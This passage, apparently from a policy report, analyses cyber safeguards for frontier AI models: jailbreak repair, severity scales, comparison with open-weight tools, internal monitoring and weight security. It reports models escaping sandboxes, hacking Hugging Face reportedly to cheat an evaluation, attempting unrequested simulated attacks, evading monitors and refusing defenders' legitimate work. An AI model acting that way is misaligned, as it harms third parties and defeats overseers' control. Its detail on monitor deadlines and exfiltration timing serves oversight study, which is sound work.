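None of this would have resolved a suspicion about Chinese access to Mythos 5. The two sides needed to compare the government's intelligence with Anthropic's login records to do that, and if the suspicion was correct, the access restrictions had failed, not the classifiers. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so the return of Fable 5 does not show whether officials came to accept that the original bypass was minor.

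### Learning about jailbreaks early

The developer, the researchers and the government should have been discussing the same document from the start. Since the suspension, Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks, to share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them, and to have a team watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

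Reports alone do not tell a developer how many jailbreaks remain, but duplicate reports help it estimate the number. Suppose two teams search independently and find *n*₁ and *n*₂ jailbreaks, of which *k* are the same. Ecologists use the following formula to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping:

total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *k*

If one team finds 10 jailbreaks, the other finds 12, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. If only 1 is the same, the estimated total is 120, and fixing the 21 they have found leaves about 99. The estimate will usually be too low, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

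*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions on four frontier models. Its researchers found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks in the two weakest models, across weapons and cyber topics, and none in the two strongest. A bug bounty suits the stronger models, where each report may help the developer fix one of a few remaining weaknesses. When hundreds of jailbreaks are still to be found, fixing them one at a time will hardly slow attackers down, so the developer should replace the safeguard.

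A method that works on one company's model may also work on another's. Meserole (2026), the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a congressional subcommittee eight days before the Fable 5 order that the Forum had set up an information-sharing mechanism with its six member firms. Developers outside the Forum will have to learn of such methods in other ways.

### How quickly a repair has to come

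The speed of repair matters a lot in the simple case because the model added about 9.6 successful attacks a year with working safeguards and 25.6 a year while a public jailbreak was circulating. Suppose 12 jailbreaks a year become public at random times and each works for *d* days until the developer fixes it. The share of the year in which at least one works is 1 − e^(−12*d*/365).

| Time until each fix | Share of the year with a working public jailbreak | Added successes per year |
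|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 10.1 |
| 7 days | 21% | 12.9 |
| 30 days | 63% | 19.6 |

The developer's original estimate stays nearly correct if jailbreaks are fixed within a day, but the added risk doubles if fixes take a month, even though the developer eventually repairs every jailbreak. The delay is counted from when attackers get the jailbreak, even if the developer learns of it later, so slow detection does as much harm as slow repair.

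Anthropic had its repaired safeguards ready within 18 days of the directive. That was fast for training a classifier, testing it with the government and negotiating a release, but it would be slow if criminals were using a public jailbreak. A developer needs a cruder measure it can apply within hours, such as sending every cybersecurity request to a weaker model until the proper fix is ready. Repairing the safeguards doesn't remove exploits the model has already written, so if monitoring shows that someone obtained one, the developer also has to warn the maker of the affected software.

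Even if the new classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, an attacker can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.99^200). Anthropic says that when the classifier doesn't block the method, the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. If so, retrying gains little, and it would be more useful to publish how often the method still leads to a working exploit.

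When a repair causes more false alarms, as this one did, the developer faces pressure to reverse it. A loosened safeguard needs retesting as much as a new one does. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, it consulted experts on new rules for the classifier, retrained it, and checked that it would still generally react to harmful and dual-use requests. For a safeguard argument, the developer should replace "generally" with a number it can compare with the one from before the change.

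### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The June talks also produced a plan for judging future jailbreaks. Newsquawk's *The White House and Anthropic are working on a framework* relays a Politico report that the two sides were developing a way to assess the severity of security flaws in new models and "guide potential government intervention". The result was the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

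The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds the scores on the four axes to get the provisional level:

- **Capability gain.** The top score of 4 means expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output lowers the score if it takes an expert to pick out the parts that work.
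- **Breadth.** A method that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization.** The score is higher the less skill with AI models an attacker needs once he knows the method.
- **Discoverability.** A public method gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work scores 0.

If the capability gain is 0, the assessor stops scoring and rates the finding CJS-0, however broad or well known the method is. The assessor measures this gain against the tools available at the time, so the same output can receive a lower severity rating later as other tools improve.

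Anthropic suggests raising the provisional level if the developer has no fix in sight, if the jailbreak combines with others, or if a single output is severe enough to require a response. The last condition corrects a weakness of adding scores. A modest jailbreak with scores of 1, 2, 2 and 2 totals 7, while one that produces an expert-level exploit but works on only one vulnerability might score 4, 0, 1 and 0, a total of 5. If the assessor couldn't raise the level, the second would have to rank below the first.

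Assessors may not lower the calculated level, so a developer cannot argue down an embarrassing result. The rule gives less protection against a developer that scores the axes too low to begin with. For example, by Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, every model could do the same, so the capability gain is 0 and the finding is CJS-0. An official who believed that the method would also reveal flaws no other model can find would score it higher. With the scale, the two sides would have seen in June exactly what they disagreed about, but they would still have needed a test like the one described above to resolve it.

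### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Anthropic is a founding member, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework is close to Anthropic's draft, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* points out. It has four similar axes, also measures gain against a moving baseline, and covers cyber jailbreaks. Each axis runs from 0 to 3:

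| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | Cyber ability similar to that of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
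| Ease of discovery | Requires large spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The Forum groups the axes into severity, meaning how serious the jailbreak is, and likelihood, meaning how easily someone could find and use it. Together they give a rating from low to critical. Separating them is useful because one can change without the other, for instance when someone posts a secret jailbreak online and immediately raises its likelihood but not its severity.

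The Forum also gives capability gain more weight by using it to set both a minimum and a maximum for the overall rating. In Anthropic's draft, only a gain of 0 caps the result, so a jailbreak with a small gain can still get a high total if it is broad, easy and public. The Forum's rule should prevent this, and should also keep a very powerful jailbreak from getting a low rating just because it is hard to find.

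As Tom's Hardware describes it, the capability gain axis compares the jailbroken model with other tools at the bottom, but with the same model without safeguards at the top. This weakens the top score, because if the unprotected model is barely better than existing tools, a jailbreak that unlocks all of its ability would fit the description of a 3 while giving attackers almost nothing new.

Developers should still handle a jailbreak that scores 0 through their ordinary policies and security ratings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

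### When to withdraw a model

Both scales are more useful for ranking jailbreaks than for deciding what to do about a model. Kumari's *Explained* describes the Forum's framework as a way to identify the most serious weaknesses and prioritise fixes. Developers have used earlier scores for the same purpose. 0DIN, for example, uses the score presented in its *JEF Framework Expansion* to sort the hundreds of reports its bug bounty receives each month. Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates flaws in ordinary software. Companies usually respond to a critical rating in that system by patching the product rather than recalling it.

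For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not promise to suspend the model. Politico reported in June that the proposed framework was meant to guide government intervention. If so, it still needs a rule that links severity levels to actions.

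A severity level is also not enough to decide on a suspension. A critical jailbreak that the developer can block within an hour may not justify one, while a less severe jailbreak with no fix might. Ten moderate jailbreaks together may expose more than a single severe one does. Kumari reports that Microsoft thinks companies should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone. A suspension can also harm defenders, as it did when the Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 for their defensive work. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers have to weigh their models' benefits to defenders when they manage cyber risks.

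The safety policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares already contain conditions for halting deployment when safeguards are insufficient. To be useful after release, such conditions need observable triggers and deadlines. A developer could commit to steps like these:

| What the developer learns | What it does |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak gives no more help than weaker models do | Fixes it in the next regular update |
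| A narrow jailbreak gives substantial new help | Blocks that kind of task for all ordinary users within a day, until a fix passes retesting |
| A broad jailbreak gives substantial new help, but is not public | Sends all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until a fix passes retesting |
| Attackers are using a broad jailbreak and the weaker-model measure fails to contain it | Suspends the model for everyone except verified defenders |

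With steps like these, a government that learned of a bypass could ask which row applied and what evidence the developer had. If the evidence was missing, the developer could take the stricter of the two plausible steps while testers gathered it. In June, that might have meant sending Fable 5's cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 for two weeks and keeping Fable 5 available for other requests.

The developer should set the conditions for restoring the model at the same time, including who will test the repair and what result they must obtain. Otherwise a suspension can last as long as the negotiations do, and users cannot tell whether the model came back because it was safer or because the two sides reached an agreement.

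## Comparing a model with the tools attackers already have

Both severity scales rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have. Developers also use this comparison to defend releasing a model. They claim a safeguard failure matters only to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere. What a model adds is usually called its marginal risk.

Anthropic relied on this claim in June 2026 when it argued against the export controls on Fable 5. OpenAI had used a version of it in August 2025 for gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Red Teaming Challenge for New Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, but the fine-tuned models still did worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model below High. In biology, they only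 slightly outperformed other open-weight models. That was mostly an inability argument. Once a model has reached High, its developer has to argue instead that the model adds little because attackers have other capable tools.

### Anthropic's rule and the Log4Shell example

Anthropic designed Fable 5's classifiers to block searches for vulnerabilities only when other widely available models would not find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic reasons that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. It does not extend this reasoning to exploits. Attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch, so Anthropic blocks the model from generating exploits automatically.

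Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks uses the same baseline. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library that became public in December 2021. Anthropic would rate a jailbreak as severe if it had led a model to discover the flaw that month, when no other tool could find it. A jailbreak that produces essentially the same output today provides no capability gain and has a severity level of zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

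The Log4Shell example makes the rule look safer than it is. Log4Shell scores zero today because it is public, which has also given defenders years to fix it. But a vulnerability that nobody has reported also scores zero if several widely available models can find it. Attackers can use any of those models, and defenders don't yet have a patch. Anthropic argues that Fable 5 should be free to find such flaws so that defenders can fix them, but this works only if defenders look for them before attackers do.

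"Widely available" also needs a definition. If a closed model finds the flaw only after a jailbreak, an attacker has to spend time on the jailbreak and may lose his account. A model he can download and run himself has neither drawback, so it is a better baseline.

### How far open-weight models trail

The weights of an open-weight model are public, so its developer cannot monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often also remove the finished model's trained refusals, for example with a technique called "abliteration".

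In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking ability of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of earlier closed models. To measure the lag, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well as each open one and counted the months between their releases.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
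|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks, five attempts each | Matches Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Matches Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| A simulated 32-step attack on a company network, ten runs | Gets as far as Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Falls below Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI concludes that the gap is now 4 to 7 months, after being 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro's gap on the network attack is more than 7 months, since it did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not at the frontier.

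The short tasks are the stronger evidence, because AISI has many of them and only a few simulated networks. Those networks have no active defenders, and a model that stalls in one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. The remaining refusals had little effect on the results, because AISI asked again when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task.

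GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber capability. Four months later, in June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched it on the short tasks. An attacker who needed only those skills could then avoid the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex by downloading GLM-5.2.

The gap may not stay at 4 to 7 months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances AISI had seen, and AISI cannot predict from its study when open models will match them. AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the browser flaws in ExploitBench. They published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an average of 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 76.2% for the leading US models.

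A gap in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that Kimi K3 is about six months behind, a smaller gap than for earlier open models, but adds that "the months are denser now". Irregular's results support him, since within seven months OpenAI's models went from never succeeding on CyScenarioBench to succeeding more than half the time.

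### Months for patching

If open-weight models keep catching up, safeguards on a closed model only delay attackers. The delay, which AISI calls preparation time, is useful if defenders use the closed model in the meantime to find and fix flaws.

OpenAI holds a similar view. In August 2026, it predicted that attackers would increasingly use AI at "unprecedented speed and scale" and said that defenders had less and less time to prepare. It uses the access programmes described earlier to give trusted defenders the strongest models before attackers have comparable ones.

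OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, gives an idea of how much patching fits into the window. In October 2026, it used an unreleased model to look for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the steps:

1. AI agents selected the 7% of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach.
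2. Other agents found 2,308 possible bugs in that code within 12 hours.
3. A third group reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
4. The last group wrote working exploits for 948 separate flaws, at an average cost of $1,279.

The system also wrote a patch for each flaw, but OpenAI's researchers had to review the exploits and patches before sending them to Linux's maintainers. After ten days, the maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 flaws in the main version of the kernel. At that rate, patching them all would take about 155 days, or five months, which would fit into a seven-month window but not a four-month one. Users would still have to install the patches.

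Disclosure can also shorten the window. By the tenth day, people were publicly reporting and discussing 299 of the flaws. An attacker who reads such a discussion needs only a model that can exploit the flaw, not one that can find it. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* quotes OpenAI as expecting that, within a few years, "even less capable models may be able to develop exploits once disclosed". The months before open models catch up at finding flaws therefore give little protection once a flaw is disclosed.

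### A baseline that keeps rising

The comparison can make a model look harmless even as attacks become more common. In the earlier residual-risk example, 1% of 1,000 attackers succeed without the model and 5% succeed with unrestricted use of it. In the table, the model and its safeguards stay the same while the other tools improve.

| Success rate with other tools | Successes without the model | Added by the safeguarded model | Total |
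|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| 3% | 30 | 4.8 | 34.8 |
| 5% | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The model's marginal risk falls to zero while the number of successful attacks rises two and a half times, so a developer that reports only the third column would appear to be making progress.

Developers can also cite each other's models as tools attackers already have. Suppose two companies release equally capable models without safeguards, and together these models add 40 successful attacks a year. Each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, because attackers would switch to the other. As a result, neither company counts any of the 40 attacks.

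A developer can fairly reply that it controls only its own releases. If it withholds a model that attackers can easily replace, it prevents no attacks and takes a tool away from defenders. This is a good reason for one company to release a model, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable. That is a question for governments, or for companies acting together. In December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that cyber misuse could come "from any frontier model in the industry" and gave this as a reason for sharing knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI admits new models likely to pose 'high' cybersecurity risk*.

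Developers could make the argument harder to abuse by counting only tools that nobody can withdraw, such as open-weight models already in circulation. This would exclude a competitor's closed model, which the competitor could still restrict, and a developer's own earlier models, such as Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic included in its June comparison. Developers could also report the total risk relative to the tools available on a fixed date, such as January 2025, alongside the marginal risk relative to today's tools.

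Even a sound baseline only supports allowing models to do what attackers can already do. thezvi mocks people who go further and argue that the "genie is out of the bottle, so release the bigger genie". Kimi K3's release may justify allowing closed models to do what Kimi K3 can do, but it does not justify removing the classifiers from a model that scores more than twice as high on ExploitBench.

### Why one matching output is not enough

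Developers sometimes show that a weaker model can produce the same exploit as the jailbroken one. An attacker also cares how often the model succeeds, how many targets it can handle and how much each success costs. In AISI and CAISI's tests, Kimi K3 completed a full attack path in one of ten runs. A developer who published only that run could claim that Kimi K3 matched a model that completes the path every time.

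The way testers set the task can also hide a difference between models. If they show a weaker model the flaw and ask for an exploit, they have already done the searching. In the Linux project, the search meant finding 948 usable flaws in more than 40 million lines of code. A weaker model might exploit many of these flaws once somebody points them out, but find few of them alone.

Testers also have to check that both models used the same flaw. In an early run of the Linux project, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of those exploits used an unknown flaw instead of the assigned one.

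The best reply to these objections is that a cheap model can make up for unreliability with repeated attempts. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and calculated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make 44 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each had an independent 5% chance of success, he would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once:

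1 − 0.95^44 ≈ 0.90

But retries help only when failures go unnoticed and the weaker model can sometimes do the task. A developer should therefore test both models on a set of unfamiliar targets, allow as many attempts as a real attacker could afford, and report each model's success rate and cost per success.

### What restrictions cost defenders

Restrictions can slow defenders while attackers use models that do not refuse. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is named for the time security teams lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining an exploit or making disguised malware readable. Bianco, who writes for Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, argued in August 2026 that attackers avoid this delay because they can choose models such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

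Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response. Most organisations would find the switch harder because running open-weight models is not part of their business. Bianco advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready.

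On ExploitBench, closed models did much better than open-weight models at developing exploits, so he goes too far in suggesting that defenders who accept closed models' restrictions increasingly get no extra ability in return. For reading logs during an incident, however, an open-weight model may be good enough. In that case, a defender using a closed model risks refusals without gaining any useful ability.

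Trusted access is supposed to solve this problem, but users complain about its lower tier, Daybreak Blue. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a robotics executive who studies security as a hobby, used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in two hours. Justicz later said that OpenAI appeared to have "nerfed" the tier, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities.

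This is one user's impression, and his own discovery shows that Daybreak Blue could be very useful. OpenAI could test the complaint by running the same set of vulnerability searches on the tier every month. Its published completion rates for the tier can't be used to check the complaint, because they cover advanced requests such as developing exploit chains.

Justicz also said that he only had to upload a photo of his driving licence to join. If that is the usual check, a criminal with a convincing licence could join too, and the restrictions within the tier would have to stop people whom the admission process should have kept out.

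### Measuring who loses more time

Whether restrictions help overall depends on how much they delay each side. Suppose attackers need two days to exploit a certain kind of flaw with an unrestricted closed model, and defenders need 20 days to patch it. Restrictions push attackers to an open-weight model and cost defenders five days in refusals. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | Attackers need | Defenders need | Time attackers have to use the exploit |
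|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 2 days | 20 days | 18 days |
| Restrictions, with a weak open-weight model available | 12 days | 25 days | 13 days |
| Restrictions, with a strong open-weight model available | 4 days | 25 days | 21 days |

The restrictions help while the open-weight model is weak and do harm once it is strong, even though the developer has changed nothing. They can't delay attackers by more than the time attackers need with the best alternative, so developers have to repeat the measurement whenever a better open-weight model appears. Developers can also give defenders quicker access, which reduces the burden on defenders without helping attackers.

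Researchers could measure these delays by giving teams of security professionals the same flawed software and asking some teams to exploit it and others to repair it. They would randomly assign each team a closed model with ordinary safeguards, the trusted-access version of that model, or the best open-weight model, and let the attacking teams try jailbreaks. OpenAI could run another test when more qualified people apply to Daybreak than it can admit at once. It would admit some at random and compare how many flaws they and the remaining applicants fix over the next few months.

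Records of real attacks would show which models criminals use, but not necessarily why. If most attackers use open-weight models, safeguards may have driven them away from better closed models, or they may never have wanted a closed model. Investigators can tell which explanation is right if they find that an attacker first tried a closed model and was refused or banned. Bianco says that some state-sponsored groups moved to models they host themselves after being banned.

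Figures for the whole software industry are less informative. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that, according to Google's threat researchers, monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities more than doubled between January and October 2026, and the number that attackers exploited followed a similar trend. The rise in disclosures may only mean that defenders are finding more flaws. A better measure would compare the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first exploitation with the time until most users install the patch. In November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, wrote that kernel fixes were arriving faster than new reports, though he added the caveat "if true".

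## Risks that safeguards against users do not cover

OpenAI's employees were already using GPT-5.3-Codex when the company released it in February 2026. An automated system checked their sessions, but only afterwards. OpenAI admitted in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, because retrospective checks cannot prevent harm or stop a model from undermining other safeguards.

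A model that cannot carry out a serious attack adds little cyber risk even when a thief steals its weights, an employee misuses it, or it does something that nobody asked for. A developer that replaces this inability argument with a misuse-safeguard argument still addresses misuse by customers, but no longer addresses these other risks.

| Risk | Why safeguards against users fall short | Argument now needed |
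|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The thief runs the model without the developer's classifiers or account system | Security: the attackers the developer is worried about, including insiders, cannot copy the weights |
| Use inside the company | Staff and research programs may bypass the product's safeguards, and can give the model access to internal systems | Internal deployment: the company limits what staff and their AI agents can do, and can stop them in time |
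| A model acting beyond its instructions | There may be no harmful request to refuse and no customer to ban | Alignment (the model almost never tries) or containment (it cannot do serious harm if it tries) |

### The dispute over long-range autonomy

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour before a High model is used internally at large scale. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It reasoned that a model would need both capabilities to succeed in copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research.

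Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments and therefore California's SB 53, which has been in force since January and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which campaigned for the law, read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

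OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The law might be lenient about how OpenAI described its compliance. A California Assembly analysis lists an amendment that exempts false or misleading statements if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

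OpenAI applied precaution unevenly. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy even though it had no robust tests or thresholds for it. The model's system card describes the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI saw the model still making progress after tens of hours. This does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could have sabotaged anything. But OpenAI's case for going without the internal safeguards was also an inability argument, and it relied on less developed tests than the cyber argument OpenAI had just abandoned.

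### Attacks that no user asked for

Five months later, other OpenAI models caused the kind of trouble that the internal safeguards were meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from the failures and began monitoring whole task runs. KQED reports that a pre-release model, apparently the same one, left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

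Also in July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to Fortune (2026), they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. A later Fortune (2026) article says they were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). The news agency Anadolu reported that the models had reached three organisations and that the tests were misconfigured.

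In these cases the developer, or a firm working for it, was running the model, so better identity checks on customers would have made no difference. Evaluations are also riskier than ordinary use in one respect, because developers often weaken a model's refusals to find out what it can do. A developer therefore needs an argument that an evaluation is safe before it knows how dangerous the model is. It can base that argument on the previous model's abilities and a generous allowance for progress.

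The argument also has to cover risks from outside testers. ITPro reported that Irregular, whose tests OpenAI relied on, was the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic (linked in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In August, OpenAI said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk evaluations.

The summer's breaches did not trigger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI has since asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not a model that sabotages its developer's own research. California sued OpenAI in November. ITPro reports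 that the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### AISI's simulation with Astra

AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Astra would attack targets outside its assignment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or suppliers they trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked either model to carry out such an attack, and all the attacks were simulated.

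OpenAI nevertheless describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Both findings can be true, because the share of runs with a completed attack depends on ability as well as inclination:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × success rate per attempt

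With invented values for the two factors, AISI's percentages could arise like this:

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Success per attempt | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 10.5% | 6.3% |
| Astra | 30% | 97.3% | 29.2% |

Here Astra attempts attacks half as often as Sol but completes more than four times as many. Sol's low success rate would have provided much of the protection, which is lost with a more capable model. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attacks each model attempted, including failed ones.

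OpenAI's flags cover only the misbehaviour its monitor detects. If the monitor detected 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags as Sol even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. These findings come from adversarial tests, so they do not show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary work.

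AISI had switched the classifiers off, so its result does not show how often a customer's copy of Astra would complete such an attack. OpenAI's conversation monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex read the model's tool calls as well as its text, and a similar monitor might block an attack whether or not a user had asked for it. Repeating the simulation with the classifiers on would measure how often the attack still succeeds. AISI's setup is more relevant to internal research runs that lack those classifiers.

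### How rarely a model must misbehave

An alignment argument has to establish that misbehaviour is very rare, because a company's agents carry out so many tasks. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in scope 99.93% of the time. At that rate, agents that met a similar temptation 100,000 times a year would leave their scope about 70 times.

A developer needs about 30,000 test runs without a violation to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below 0.01%. That rate would still allow up to ten violations in the 100,000 cases. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as at work. In a correction to Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings, and it listed the model's awareness of being evaluated among the limitations.

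For these reasons, a developer will usually also need containment. The alignment evidence can then support a more modest claim, for instance that attempts are rare enough for human responders to handle each one.

### Safeguards before any release

OpenAI requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so it can no longer wait until a model at that level is finished to build the safeguards it needs to sell it. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named two routes to harm: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. It noted that such actions are a risk during internal development as well as after release.

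The Hugging Face attack caused some of the August pauses, and the new assessment of Astra caused others. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also suspended reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Many Astra projects remained paused until they met the company's strictest security rules.

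The company also closed a gap in its monitoring, which had not covered every training and evaluation run in which models used tools. The new system checks a model's internal activity at each step of its output and passes suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

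These deadlines allow roughly an hour between detection and a pause. That is short compared with the 41 hours Astra needed for its browser attack, but GPT-5.5 decoded a compiled program in less than 11 minutes, and an agent that already has a working exploit could do serious damage within the hour. The isolation therefore has to hold long enough for people to respond. OpenAI designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a route to the internet.

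In August, Anthropic claimed instead that its safety guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). After its own models had breached outside organisations, Anthropic needed to support that claim with test results. It could blame the breaches on faulty test setups, but an argument that a model is safe to use internally has to allow for faulty setups.

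### Keeping the weights secure

Stolen weights are a more lasting problem than a jailbreak because the developer cannot patch or withdraw the thief's copy. The GPT-5.3-Codex card lists OpenAI's defences as access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing traffic, monitoring and a programme against insider threats. It gives no test results for them, so readers cannot tell from the card whether they would stop a capable thief. The passage also still refers to the weights behind ChatGPT agent, a product from 2025.

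For Astra, OpenAI added encryption and tighter access controls for checkpoints, the saved versions of a model. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key. It protects less against someone who controls a machine running the model, because that machine must be able to use the decrypted weights.

Limits on outgoing traffic give defenders time. Copying one terabyte of model weights over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes, less than OpenAI's 30-minute target for an alert. If the company caps outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second, copying them takes about 22 hours, and a monitoring team has a realistic chance of stopping the theft.

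A developer arguing that its model weights are secure should specify which thieves the argument covers, since a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service and a trusted engineer have different means. The evidence would come from staged thefts, including some by testers with an employee's ordinary access. The developer should record how far each attempt got and when someone noticed it. It also has to decide how long the protection must last, since a theft matters most in a model's first months, before open-weight models catch up.

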